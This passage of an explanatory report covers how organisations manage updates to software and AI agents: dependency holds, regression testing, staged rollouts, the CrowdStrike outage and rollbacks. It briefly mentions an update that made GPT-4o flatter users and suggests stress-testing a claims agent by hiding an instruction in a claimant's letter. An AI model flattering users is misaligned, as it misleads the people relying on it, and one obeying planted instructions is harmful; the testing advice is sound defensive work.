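*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting to install an update works only because other people don't wait. Those who install at once become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone who waits. If everyone waited a week, a malicious version would go unused for that week, and then everyone would install it together.

The usual reply to the objection that waiting would end early testing is that people can find a malicious update without being its victims. The package is public during the waiting period, so security companies can scan it and the real publisher can notice a release it didn't make. An Nx maintainer withdrew the malicious version of Nx Console within minutes, and Cyberhaven's own security team found the malicious version of its extension, in both cases without thousands of customers having to install the update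 first. An organisation can also keep some early testing by letting a small group install the update on machines that hold nothing valuable.

This reply is convincing for hijacks of well-known packages, but less so for obscure ones, which hardly anyone examines, so a week without reports is little evidence that they are safe. It is also weak for regressions. No scanner would have detected that Claude Code was forgetting why it had made an edit, and Anthropic learned of the fault from users. If all of them had waited a week to update, Anthropic would probably have started investigating a week later. Groups that update early can help catch regressions, but only if they do enough ordinary work with the agent to notice them.

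Attackers might also adapt to holds. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that the evidence for holds comes from a period when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If most targets waited a week, an attacker could write code that stayed inactive for two weeks. Scanners could still inspect that code, but Datadog warns that code which doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover, and that scanners detect only the signs they have rules for. Hiding for longer would also be riskier for attackers, since a stolen publishing account may stop working and the real publisher has more time to notice. Widespread holds are too recent for anyone to know how these effects would balance.

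The free-rider post argues for moving the delay into the registry instead. A publisher would upload a release to a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it for a few days before anyone else installed it. The registry could also notify all the maintainers of a waiting release. This would protect people who never configured a hold and those who bypass their project's hold by installing one package by hand. Debian, the Linux distribution, already makes most new packages wait two to ten days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing". For Ruby packages, the community server gem.coop offers a feed that holds every release for 48 hours. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes sharing the risk differently, by releasing each version to a growing share of users.

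### Letting urgent fixes through

Any hold that covers security fixes will eventually block one that an organisation needs that day. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* describes how this happens in a typical Python project. A package's maintainers announce a flaw and release a repaired version. The project's audit tool picks up the announcement and fails the build because the installed version is vulnerable, but the hold prevents the installer from getting the repaired one. Unless someone makes an exception, the project stays vulnerable and its builds keep failing until the hold ends.

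Dependabot opens security updates immediately instead of holding them. It also overrides pnpm's and Yarn's own holds on those updates, which could otherwise block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the hold on a package if the version in use has a published security warning. Bundler users can set the hold to zero for a single command.

An organisation on Claude Code's stable channel can get an urgent fix by switching to the latest channel, but it will also get that week's other changes.

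Any exception to the hold also gives attackers a way around it. *on dependency cooldowns* describes a possible attack in which someone publishes a malicious version and then gets a CVE, a catalogue number for a security flaw, assigned to the previous version. Tools that rush security updates would deliver the malicious version at once, so the most security-conscious customers might be the first to install it. The post gives no example of this happening, but an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account can already easily write "urgent security fix" in the release notes.

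Such a trick is hard to detect from publication records alone. pnpm has a separate optional rule that refuses a release if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded JavaScript packages, it blocked 16 of them, 14 because of a single genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. None of the variations he tried could distinguish a recent fix of that kind from an attack. The axios attacker's release for an older version of the package even carried the same account name as the maintainers' previous release.

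An exception based on the publisher's reputation has a different weakness. InfoQ (2026) called VS Code's exemption for trusted publishers a strange choice. These publishers may have better security than most, but an attacker who got past it would reach many people with no delay. The hijack of Microsoft's durabletask package in May showed that even a large company's package can be compromised.

Exceptions also tend to stay in place after the emergency ends. If an administrator exempts a whole package to get one repair and never removes the exemption, the next hijacked version of that package will arrive without delay. Over time, the list of exemptions fills up with the packages that matter most for security. Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, is testing a safer design where the user approves one exact version and the hold still applies to the next one.

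Before approving that version, the organisation should look for evidence that doesn't come from the account that published it, such as a report by the researcher who found the flaw or a warning from a security agency. It should also compare the new code with the old where both are available, because a repair for one flaw should rarely need to add a new network address or read the user's passwords. In the model above, spending an hour on these checks adds only about 0.04 to the expected loss, even at the higher exploitation rate of 0.1 a day, compared with 1.8 for leaving the flaw open for two days.

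## How can an organisation tell whether an update changes its agents' behaviour?

An organisation that delays an update for a week can use that time to test the new version on its own work. The vendor's benchmark scores aren't enough, because an agent can score higher on average and still fail at jobs it used to do well.

An update can raise an agent's overall accuracy while introducing errors in cases the old version handled correctly. Suppose an insurer tests two versions of its claims agent on 1,000 past claims for which it knows the right outcome. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 820. The update may have fixed 20 claims and spoiled none, or fixed 70 and spoiled 50. In the second case, staff who have learned which claims they can safely leave to the agent would have no reason to expect failures on claims like those 50.

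### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways:

- Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, who introduced the measure, divide the negative flips by all the cases tested. For the insurer, that is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
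- Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the cases the old version got right. That is 50 out of 800, or 6.25%.

The two rates are close here because the old version was usually right, but they can be far apart when it was not. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of the small model Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, and its successor solved 30%. Negative flips made up only 2% of all the problems but about 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved, and the second figure is the one that someone who relies on the old version needs.

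Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same pictures, changing only the random starting values. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images without changing the overall accuracy. In another test, they trained the new network to imitate the old one, mainly where the old one was right. This reduced the share of images with new errors from 6.4% to about 2.4%, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

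Echterhoff and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and adapted both to a language-understanding test, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. Such negative flips were generally rarer when the new model was much better than the old one. The researchers cut them by up to 40% with an add-on that steers the new model towards the old one's answers where the new model would otherwise be wrong. Training the add-on requires access to both models' weights, so a vendor could use it but a customer of a hosted model could not. The models tested were far weaker than today's, so their flip rates are a poor guide to current updates.

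Some answers change only by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. To separate real changes from chance, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested small open models on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, meaning that the difference was larger than random variation would normally explain. It was better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics.

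Asking each question only once flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 were probably noise, and missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. Even ten attempts leave some doubt, since a model's score on a question it always answers correctly can only fall. For a second pair of models, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, Cacioli found no more reliable deteriorations than shuffling the version labels at random could produce.

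### Can signals from the model predict flips?

If an organisation could tell which requests were likely to flip, it could send those to a person or back to the old model. In August 2026 Sheng and Lu tested signals that might predict flips on six pairs of successive open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. Some signals came from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much less probability the old model assigned to the new model's answer.

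Each signal's score is the probability that it would rank a random flip as riskier than a random case that did not flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the main multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are. Over all the questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. Signals that compared the versions did better on programming and harder maths, and some still did well without using the correct answers. No signal was best for every task or every update.

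Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This brought a clear gain in only one of the three cases they describe. In that case, a programming test with 164 problems, it repaired 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. They had also chosen the risk signal after seeing the results. Most commercial providers do not expose the internal values that these signals need, so for now a customer with a hosted agent has to find the flips by testing.

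### Testing an update before adopting it

The insurer should start by recording the agent's real tasks, including the documents it read and the tool responses it received. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen regression suite that covers the main kinds of work and past failures. The organisation reruns the suite whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. Staff should first remove any passwords and keys from the recordings, because an attacker used credentials from recorded sessions to get into Cursor's systems.

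Recordings can also replace parts of the system during a test. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen steps and plays back recorded responses at the others. In a trial on six recorded failures, a full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a model. This method suits testing a change to the harness. A new model is harder to test this way because it may open a document that the old one never opened, and the recording will not contain a response for that step. Testing a new model properly usually requires a working copy of the insurer's systems with invented customers and no real money.

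Next, the insurer sets its acceptance rules before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a version they already want. In a method Chishti and colleagues proposed in April 2026, the organisation writes down what the agent must do, sorts the test tasks by risk and sets a threshold for each category. If any category misses its threshold, a compatibility gate blocks the update for review. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time and commit no security violations. *CASPER* (2026) also favours judging groups of similar tasks, because a single case is too small a unit when a model's outputs vary, and one overall average is too coarse.

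The evidence for compatibility gates is still thin. When Chishti and colleagues tried their 25 prompts on successive Claude models, they found changes that an overall score could have hidden. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested data in an extra layer, which could break a program that expected the old format. But they ran the prompts by hand and chose their thresholds by intuition, so their trial can't show how often a gate would block a good update or let a bad one through.

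The insurer then runs both versions several times on the same tasks, over the same few days, so that a change in the provider's serving system is likely to affect both. One run of each is not enough, because an agent's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off random sampling did not remove the variation.

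Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. One agent in that study solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. An insurer that wants identical claims to get identical decisions should compare both figures across versions. It should also report when it has too few runs to tell the versions apart. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

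Comparing final answers is not enough to tell whether an update has changed an agent's behaviour. Both versions might reject a claim, but one might do so without opening the medical report. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, warn that a monitor that checks only outputs will miss changes in how an agent reaches them. They propose also comparing records of the agent's reasoning, though they have tried this only in a simulation with 17 agents.

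A simpler measure comes from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*. It sorts what the system does with each request into types, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. The drift statistic is the share of requests for which the type changes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the types of outcome the two versions choose for request x. Suppose that, of the 1,000 claims, the new claims agent refers 30 to staff that the old one decided itself, and decides 20 that the old one referred. Referrals rise by only ten, but the type of outcome changes for 50 claims, so D is 5%. The insurer can examine those 50 claims, of which the most urgent are the 20 that no longer reach a person.

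D cannot detect a change within one type of outcome. If both versions pay a claim but the new one pays ten times too much, D stays the same. Random variation can also raise D when nothing has changed, so the insurer should first compare the old version with itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows how repeat runs help distinguish a change between versions from random variation. When GPT-3.5 answered the same survey questions twice, the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of them for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the answers changed between March and June. Abbas and colleagues propose D as part of a conceptual framework and have not tested it on a real system.

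Finally, someone has to read the flips. Some will turn out to come from mistakes in the insurer's answer key, and some will matter much more than others. If all the serious ones involve one kind of claim, the insurer can keep the old version for those claims until the provider retires it, and adopt the new version for everything else. The insurer then adds any real failures to the test suite for next time.

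This procedure works only for updates that wait for approval. The insurer cannot test a change to the provider's serving system or safety filters in advance. But it can rerun the suite every week or so and compare the results with earlier ones, which at least reveals a change soon after it happens.

### How many tasks are enough?

Small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds at 80% of tasks and the insurer wants to know if the new one has fallen to 77%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is approximately:

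n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, this gives about 2,900 tasks per version. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good versions would give a false alarm one time in 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would miss a real three-point fall one time in five. With only 100 tasks per version, the insurer could reliably detect only falls of about 18 points or more.

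Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because the comparison no longer depends on which version happened to get the tasks that are hard for any version. The bracket in the formula then becomes b + c − (b − c)², where b is the share of negative flips among all tasks and c is the share of positive flips. A given difference between the versions is easier to detect when fewer tasks flip in either direction.

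| Design for detecting a fall from 80% to 77% | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | About 2,900 per version |
| Same tasks, 10% negative and 7% positive flips | About 1,500 |
| Same tasks, 5% negative and 2% positive flips | About 600 |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction in real data. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Kotawala also found that several common sample-size calculators make it easy to end up with half the required number of questions. In one example, 1,028 questions were needed, but a user who adjusted the calculator's result for pairing in the obvious way would get 515.

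The tasks also have to be independent. Running 300 claims ten times provides less evidence than running 3,000 different claims, and testing 300 nearly identical windscreen claims reveals little about how an agent handles house fires. A statistical library described in *evalci* (2026) accounts for repeated runs by grouping the answers to each question. Repeating tasks still helps to distinguish two versions on a fixed suite. For the 500 software repair tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, or 4,500 jobs for each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

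Bhardwaj estimates that one check of a complex agent, with 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear saves money, and it reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Another way to save money is to compare full records of the agent's actions, which contain more information than a pass or a fail. In one test, this detected 86% of behaviour changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. However, the 7,605 runs in those experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, so the tasks were much simpler than the ones in the cost estimate.

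Few organisations could run a full test on every release of an agent that changes almost daily. A sensible compromise is to run a short suite covering the most dangerous tasks on every release, and the full test when the model changes.

### How a test misled people about GPT-4

A large sample does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In 2023 Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of their study, they asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

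All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test, on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "not prime". The paper argues that neither snapshot could really do the task, and that the update had only reversed the guess.

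Chen and colleagues revised the study in October 2023 to use 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and this time accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The two tests probably gave different results for the March snapshot because the critics had left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues chose their non-primes at random, and most of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Depending on the numbers chosen, the same update looked like a total collapse, a large decline or no real loss of ability.

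The programming result had a different problem. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March snapshot's solutions and 10% of the June snapshot's. The June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the submissions invalid. The critics objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June snapshot did better than the March one, passing 70% of the problems compared with 52%.

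The update would have broken a product that fed GPT-4's output directly into another program, even if its instructions asked for code only, but it would have given a programmer reading the answers a better assistant. A regression suite should therefore score format and correctness separately. Chishti and colleagues cite only the fall from 52% to 10% and say it happened "without any version change", although the study compared two dated snapshots.

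### What tests miss

Test suites contain few long sessions because such sessions are slow and expensive to run. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested never condensed their conversations, so the study doesn't show how much variation condensing adds. The bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few test suites include a pause that long. An organisation whose agents work all day should test some full-length sessions with realistic pauses, even if it can run only a few.

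Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a serious mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 claims a month would see 100 serious mistakes a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testers need fewer runs if they create a dangerous situation on purpose, for example by hiding an instruction to the agent in a claimant's letter. This shows how the agent reacts to that situation, but not how often it will meet others that nobody thought of.

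Test suites omit some qualities because nobody thought to measure them. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not measure flattery, and Chishti and colleagues admit they wrote their prompts around failures they already expected. Bhardwaj suggests checking a suite by deliberately damaging the agent's prompt or tools and seeing whether the tests detect the damage. This exposes weak tests, but only for the kinds of damage someone thought to try.

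People can sometimes notice a change that no test was designed to detect, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update. An insurer could ask experienced claims staff to work with the new version for a few days without a checklist, and investigate anything that bothers them before rolling the update out further.

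## How are updates released in stages and withdrawn when they fail?

An update that passes its tests can still fail in ordinary use, so vendors and IT departments often use a staged rollout. They release the update to a small share of the fleet, check the results and then give it to more. If a check fails, they return the affected copies to an earlier version, a step called a rollback. Neither works well unless someone has decided beforehand who can stop the release, what counts as a failure and which version to go back to.

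### Change control

Many organisations make those decisions through change control, a set of written rules about who may alter a working system and how. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) that a group, such as a Configuration Control Board, approve changes. Whoever proposes a change gives the board a test plan, a schedule and the test results. The rules also cover who has access to make the change and how to reverse it if it causes problems.

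An organisation can approve some routine kinds of change in advance, so the board does not have to review each one. NIST's examples include vendors' security patches and new antivirus signatures, though staff still test and document these before installing them. Urgent repairs get a faster review. If someone makes a change outside the process, the organisation tests it afterwards and decides whether to approve it.

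An insurer that runs a claims agent might approve small client releases in advance, if each one passes a short regression suite. It might require a named claims manager and a named security officer to approve a new model or a tool that can make payments. For a flaw that attackers are already using, an engineer on call could install the fix with one manager's agreement and explain it to the board the next day. The insurer should hesitate to approve all "security patches" in advance, because Claude Code's security fixes come with new features and changed defaults.

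NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* recommends sorting machines into groups with similar needs and writing a maintenance plan for each group. A small "canary" group installs a routine patch first. In a large rollout, technically skilled staff might try it for a few days, followed by a larger group of volunteers for a few weeks. Everyone else then has some choice about when to install it, up to a deadline. In an emergency, NIST would still use canaries, but only for a few minutes to a few hours. NIST also warns that neglecting routine patches makes emergencies harder, because an urgent patch may not install until all the earlier ones are in place.

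### Controls in browsers, operating systems and coding agents

Google's *Chrome browser release channels* advises companies to keep 5% of their users on the Beta channel, which runs four to six weeks ahead of the stable one, and to put IT staff on Beta or the earlier Dev channel. Google also rolls out each stable version over a few weeks. Google's *Manage Chrome updates (Windows)* says the company sometimes stops rolling out a minor version partway through because a bug or security fix requires a newer one. An administrator who has pinned that version may then be deploying a build with known bugs.

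Google can change Chrome and its operating system, ChromeOS, without issuing a new version. It uses remote switches, called variations, to try features on small groups and to turn off features that cause trouble. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* lists three options for administrators: accept all variations, only critical fixes, or none. Accepting only critical fixes suits an organisation that controls versions itself, because it blocks experiments but still lets Google withdraw a dangerous feature. ChromeOS also has a long-term support channel, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise & Education FAQ*.

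With Claude Code, an IT department can leave a test group on the "latest" channel and put everyone else on "stable". The test group then has about a week to find problems in the installed program, but changes on Anthropic's servers can reach both groups at the same time.

Chrome has a similar gap. Google's *Manage Chrome updates (Chrome Enterprise Core)* explains that turning off browser updates does not stop updates to components such as Widevine, which plays protected video. Those components have their own setting, which does not apply to all of them. An administrator who overlooks a second update channel may wrongly believe that a fleet is frozen, as many of CrowdStrike's customers did in July 2024.

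### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of those in use, according to Microsoft's estimate in Doan and Day (2024), *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. Like many agents, Falcon receives program updates and configuration updates by different routes, although it is not a language-model agent.

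CrowdStrike released its installed program, known as the sensor, in stages. It used each new version internally, gave it to early adopters and then released it generally. Customers could choose the newest version or either of the previous two. CrowdStrike also sent out configuration files, which it calls Rapid Response Content, that specified what suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. According to Government Technology, it issued 10 to 12 of these updates on an average day and sent each one to all users at the same time.

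CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, from February 2024. This version added a detection type for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of the new type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike's tests did not reveal the mismatch because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value. The first four sets of detection rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also used a wildcard there.

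On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of rules in a file named Channel File 291. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program passed the file because the definition it checked against allowed 21 fields. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value and went past the end of the list in memory. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this error crashed Windows itself.

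The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, or 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It affected Windows computers running sensor 7.11 or later that were online in that period. Customers who had chosen an older sensor version also received the file, because their choice applied only to the program. If that version was 7.11 or later, it contained the same mismatch.

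CrowdStrike replaced the file within 78 minutes, but repairing the crashed computers took days. Staff had to apply the recommended workaround to each computer by hand unless administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive told Congress that the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July and that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

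Meyers also said CrowdStrike had not put content updates through the process it used for code because they were "strictly configuration information", according to The Record. Yet a faulty content update still stopped customers' computers from starting. Agent vendors can easily make the same mistake with system prompts, default settings and remote switches, which seem minor because they contain no new code.

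CrowdStrike made several changes afterwards:

- Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches, and the sensor checks that a value exists before reading it. CrowdStrike also prepared this repair for older sensors back to 7.11.
- Its tests now include a specific value in every field, and it tests every new set of rules before release.
- New content goes to a canary group and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike watches the results for a while at each step and can reverse the release.
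- Customers can take content early, at general release, later or not at all.

By July 2025, customers could also pin a content version and set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). By then the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and move the affected computer into a safe mode.

Customers who wait for content do not have the newest information about threats, as Meyers acknowledged in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. But even a very short first stage would have helped in July 2024. The file crashed sensors the next time Windows sent them a certain kind of routine notification, so releasing it to a thousand computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 updates a day, which left about two hours between them.

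### How large should the first group be?

Most faults in agents are much rarer than CrowdStrike's. If a fault affects a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an update causes a fault in one of every 10,000 sessions, the vendor needs to observe about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In a fleet of one million agents that each run one session a day, releasing the update to 1% of agents covers 10,000 sessions a day, so this takes three days and causes about three failures. Releasing it to the whole fleet for those three days would cause about 300.

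| Share of the fleet | Time to reach 30,000 sessions | Failures for each day the update stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 days | 0.1 |
| 1% | 3 days | 1 |
| 10% | About 7 hours | 10 |
| 100% | About 43 minutes | 100 |

Releasing an update to a small group first limits the damage from a fault while people work out that the update caused it. In practice they take days to connect a few odd reports with an update, as the regressions in Claude Code showed. A release to the whole fleet would reveal the fault fastest, and the vendor would gain little from a small first group if it could recognise the first failure and reverse the update instantly.

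The calculation also assumes that someone can tell the failures apart from ordinary trouble, which is easier for a deleted home directory than for a slightly worse answer. Suppose one session in 1,000 already leads to a complaint, and the update adds one more complaint in every 10,000 sessions. With the same error rates as in the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the increase against the rest of the fleet would take nearly three months with a 1% group and nine or ten days with a 10% group. This is a good reason to enlarge the group in steps instead of trying to detect every problem in the smallest one.

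Counting sessions can also mislead when a fault depends on the machine. If one computer in 10,000 has a setting that makes the agent fail every time, a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including such a computer. Running the same group for another week adds sessions but does not improve that chance, while expanding the group to 30,000 computers raises it to 95%.

Three days may be too long to wait for an urgent security fix. One hour with the 1% group would provide about 420 sessions if use were even through the day. With that many sessions, the vendor has a 95% chance or better of catching a fault only if it affects at least one session in about 140. The vendor can therefore use NIST's short emergency canary to confirm that a patch does not break the software outright, but still has to watch for rarer faults after releasing it widely.

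### Faults that take time to appear

Some faults appear only after time has passed, no matter how many people have the update. One bug in Claude Code affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a million users could have worked for 50 minutes without triggering it. An agent that prepares accounts at the end of each month may not use a broken feature for weeks. Another agent may slow down only after its memory has filled with notes.

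A stage should therefore have a minimum length as well as a minimum number of sessions. A soak period sets this minimum length. Unlike a holding period, it works only if somebody is using the new version. The right length depends on the agent's work. A day may be enough for an agent that answers short questions, while an agent with weekly jobs needs at least a week.

Even a long soak period tests an update only under the conditions that occur during it. The mismatch that led to CrowdStrike's outage on 19 July had been on customers' computers for nearly five months, and the rules the company sent out in that time worked as expected. A vendor that changes a prompt or a remote switch therefore cannot assume the change is safe because the installed program has run for months without trouble.

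### When the early group is different

NIST suggests releasing a patch first to system administrators and security engineers, who can describe a problem well and often repair their own computers. But their work may be quite unlike everyone else's. NIST says the second group should ideally represent everyone who will use the patch, though it also suggests using volunteers, whose work may also differ from their colleagues'. A vendor's own staff can be unrepresentative too, as Anthropic's were with Claude Code.

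Suppose accountants make up 2% of the million-agent fleet, and a fault affects one in 200 of their sessions and nobody else's. The overall failure rate is still one session in 10,000. A 1% group chosen at random would include about 200 accountants and have about one failure a day, while a group of 10,000 programmers would have none, even after a year.

Random selection solves this problem for common kinds of work. To cover rarer kinds, the organisation should deliberately include some people from each department, operating system and language. It may not want an agent that approves payments in the first group, but if it updates all such agents last, the most dangerous work gets no trial. The insurer could include a few of these agents early and have a person confirm each payment.

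### Deciding to roll back

Teams can agree on the conditions for a rollback more easily before a release than during an outage. *When Startup Checks Lie* (Cai, 2026) describes an April 2026 update to the agent OpenClaw. The update installed cleanly, and the agent restarted and passed its first checks. Under real use, the agent's requests to a model repeatedly timed out, both in ordinary replies and in a review that used several models. Cai returned to the previous version without finding the cause, because the failures kept recurring and a working version was available.

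Cai now spends about ten minutes after each update running an ordinary task and one important advanced task. If both time out repeatedly within the first 10 to 15 minutes, Cai rolls the update back. This is one user's experience with one installation, and ten minutes would not reveal a fault like Claude Code's. But the rule is specific enough for an engineer to follow even when tired.

Cai made a backup before returning to the old version, then tested the same two tasks and watched for new timeouts. During the rollback, a checking tool reported missing files, which looked like a failure. Cai compared the report with the official package and found that the files had never belonged to that version.

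Organisations that roll back an update early still need to find out why it failed. In August 2025 NIST added a control to its security catalogue under which organisations review the cause, draw up a plan and carry it out.

### What a rollback cannot restore

Rolling back a faulty version affects only later decisions. If the insurer's agent has already decided 1,000 claims with that version, the insurer still has to review them, reopen the wrong decisions and recover any mistaken payments. It can find those claims quickly only if it recorded which version handled each one. Some actions, such as sending a customer's medical file to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

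The faulty version may also have changed what the old version will read. For example, if it saved a wrong rule in the agent's memory about which injuries a policy covers, the old version can go on using that rule. The insurer would need a copy of the memory from before the update, but restoring it would also erase correct notes the agent had made since.

Chrome saves a copy of each user's data after every major update and keeps the three most recent, so a rollback can restore bookmarks and passwords. Users who do not synchronise their data with Google still lose whatever they stored between the update and the rollback. Google's rollback policy covers only the three latest major releases.

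Offline installations cannot receive a rollback. A laptop that got the faulty version on Friday and stayed shut over the weekend may still start up on that version on Monday. A Claude Code session left open for days will also keep running the faulty version, because the program changes versions only when it restarts.

Rolling back a bad update can also restore known flaws, because it removes any security fix the update contained. The vendor can avoid this by publishing a new version that keeps the fix and removes the fault, or by switching off only the faulty feature. Switching off the feature is often faster, but NIST advises organisations to set dates for both installing the permanent repair and removing the temporary measure.

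A minimum version can also block a rollback. Organisations may set one in Claude Code to keep employees off versions with known flaws. Anthropic says the updater will then not install anything lower, so an administrator who needs an older version has to lower the minimum first.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

A rollback can succeed at first and then fail. On 25 July 2026, at about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI released a configuration update that changed how its systems routed requests. The change was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, which could no longer retrieve essential user data. Some people could not log in to or use ChatGPT, the API or Codex, according to OpenAI's incident report (2026).

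Engineers rolled back the configuration and restored service by about 2:50. They also meant to block the faulty configuration from going out again, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. At about 4:24 an automated deployment applied the same configuration again. The engineers repeated the rollback, put the correct block in place and had all services working by 4:58.

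The two outages lasted about 51 and 34 minutes, with an hour and a half of normal service between them. In that interval, a check that users could log in would have passed, because the remaining fault was in the system that decided what to deploy next. OpenAI later removed the configuration and fixed the bug. It also planned to check configurations against the versions of the services that use them, watch early rollouts for longer, and stop automated deployments from reapplying anything its engineers have blocked.

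Customers can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a programmer installs an older version of Claude Code by hand but leaves automatic updates on, the next background check may reinstall the bad version. The organisation can prevent this by setting a maximum version that the updater will not exceed, then remove the limit once a fixed version is available. It should also test the limit by letting one machine run a full update check before telling everyone the problem is over.

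### Halting agents

A rollback returns agents to an earlier version, while a halt stops them from working. An organisation may need a halt when agents are deleting files or sending out data, because even a quick rollback leaves them active until it finishes. It may also need one when nobody knows which earlier version is safe, for example after an attacker has had access to the update channel for weeks.

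Different ways of halting an agent stop different things. If the model runs on a provider's servers, cancelling the agent's key to that service prevents it from choosing another step, but a command it has already started can continue. Cancelling its passwords for email, payments or databases protects those systems even if the program keeps running. Disconnecting the computer from the network stops the agent from acting on outside systems, but it can still damage local files. Setting Claude Code's maximum version below the faulty one prevents affected copies from starting but doesn't end sessions that are already open.

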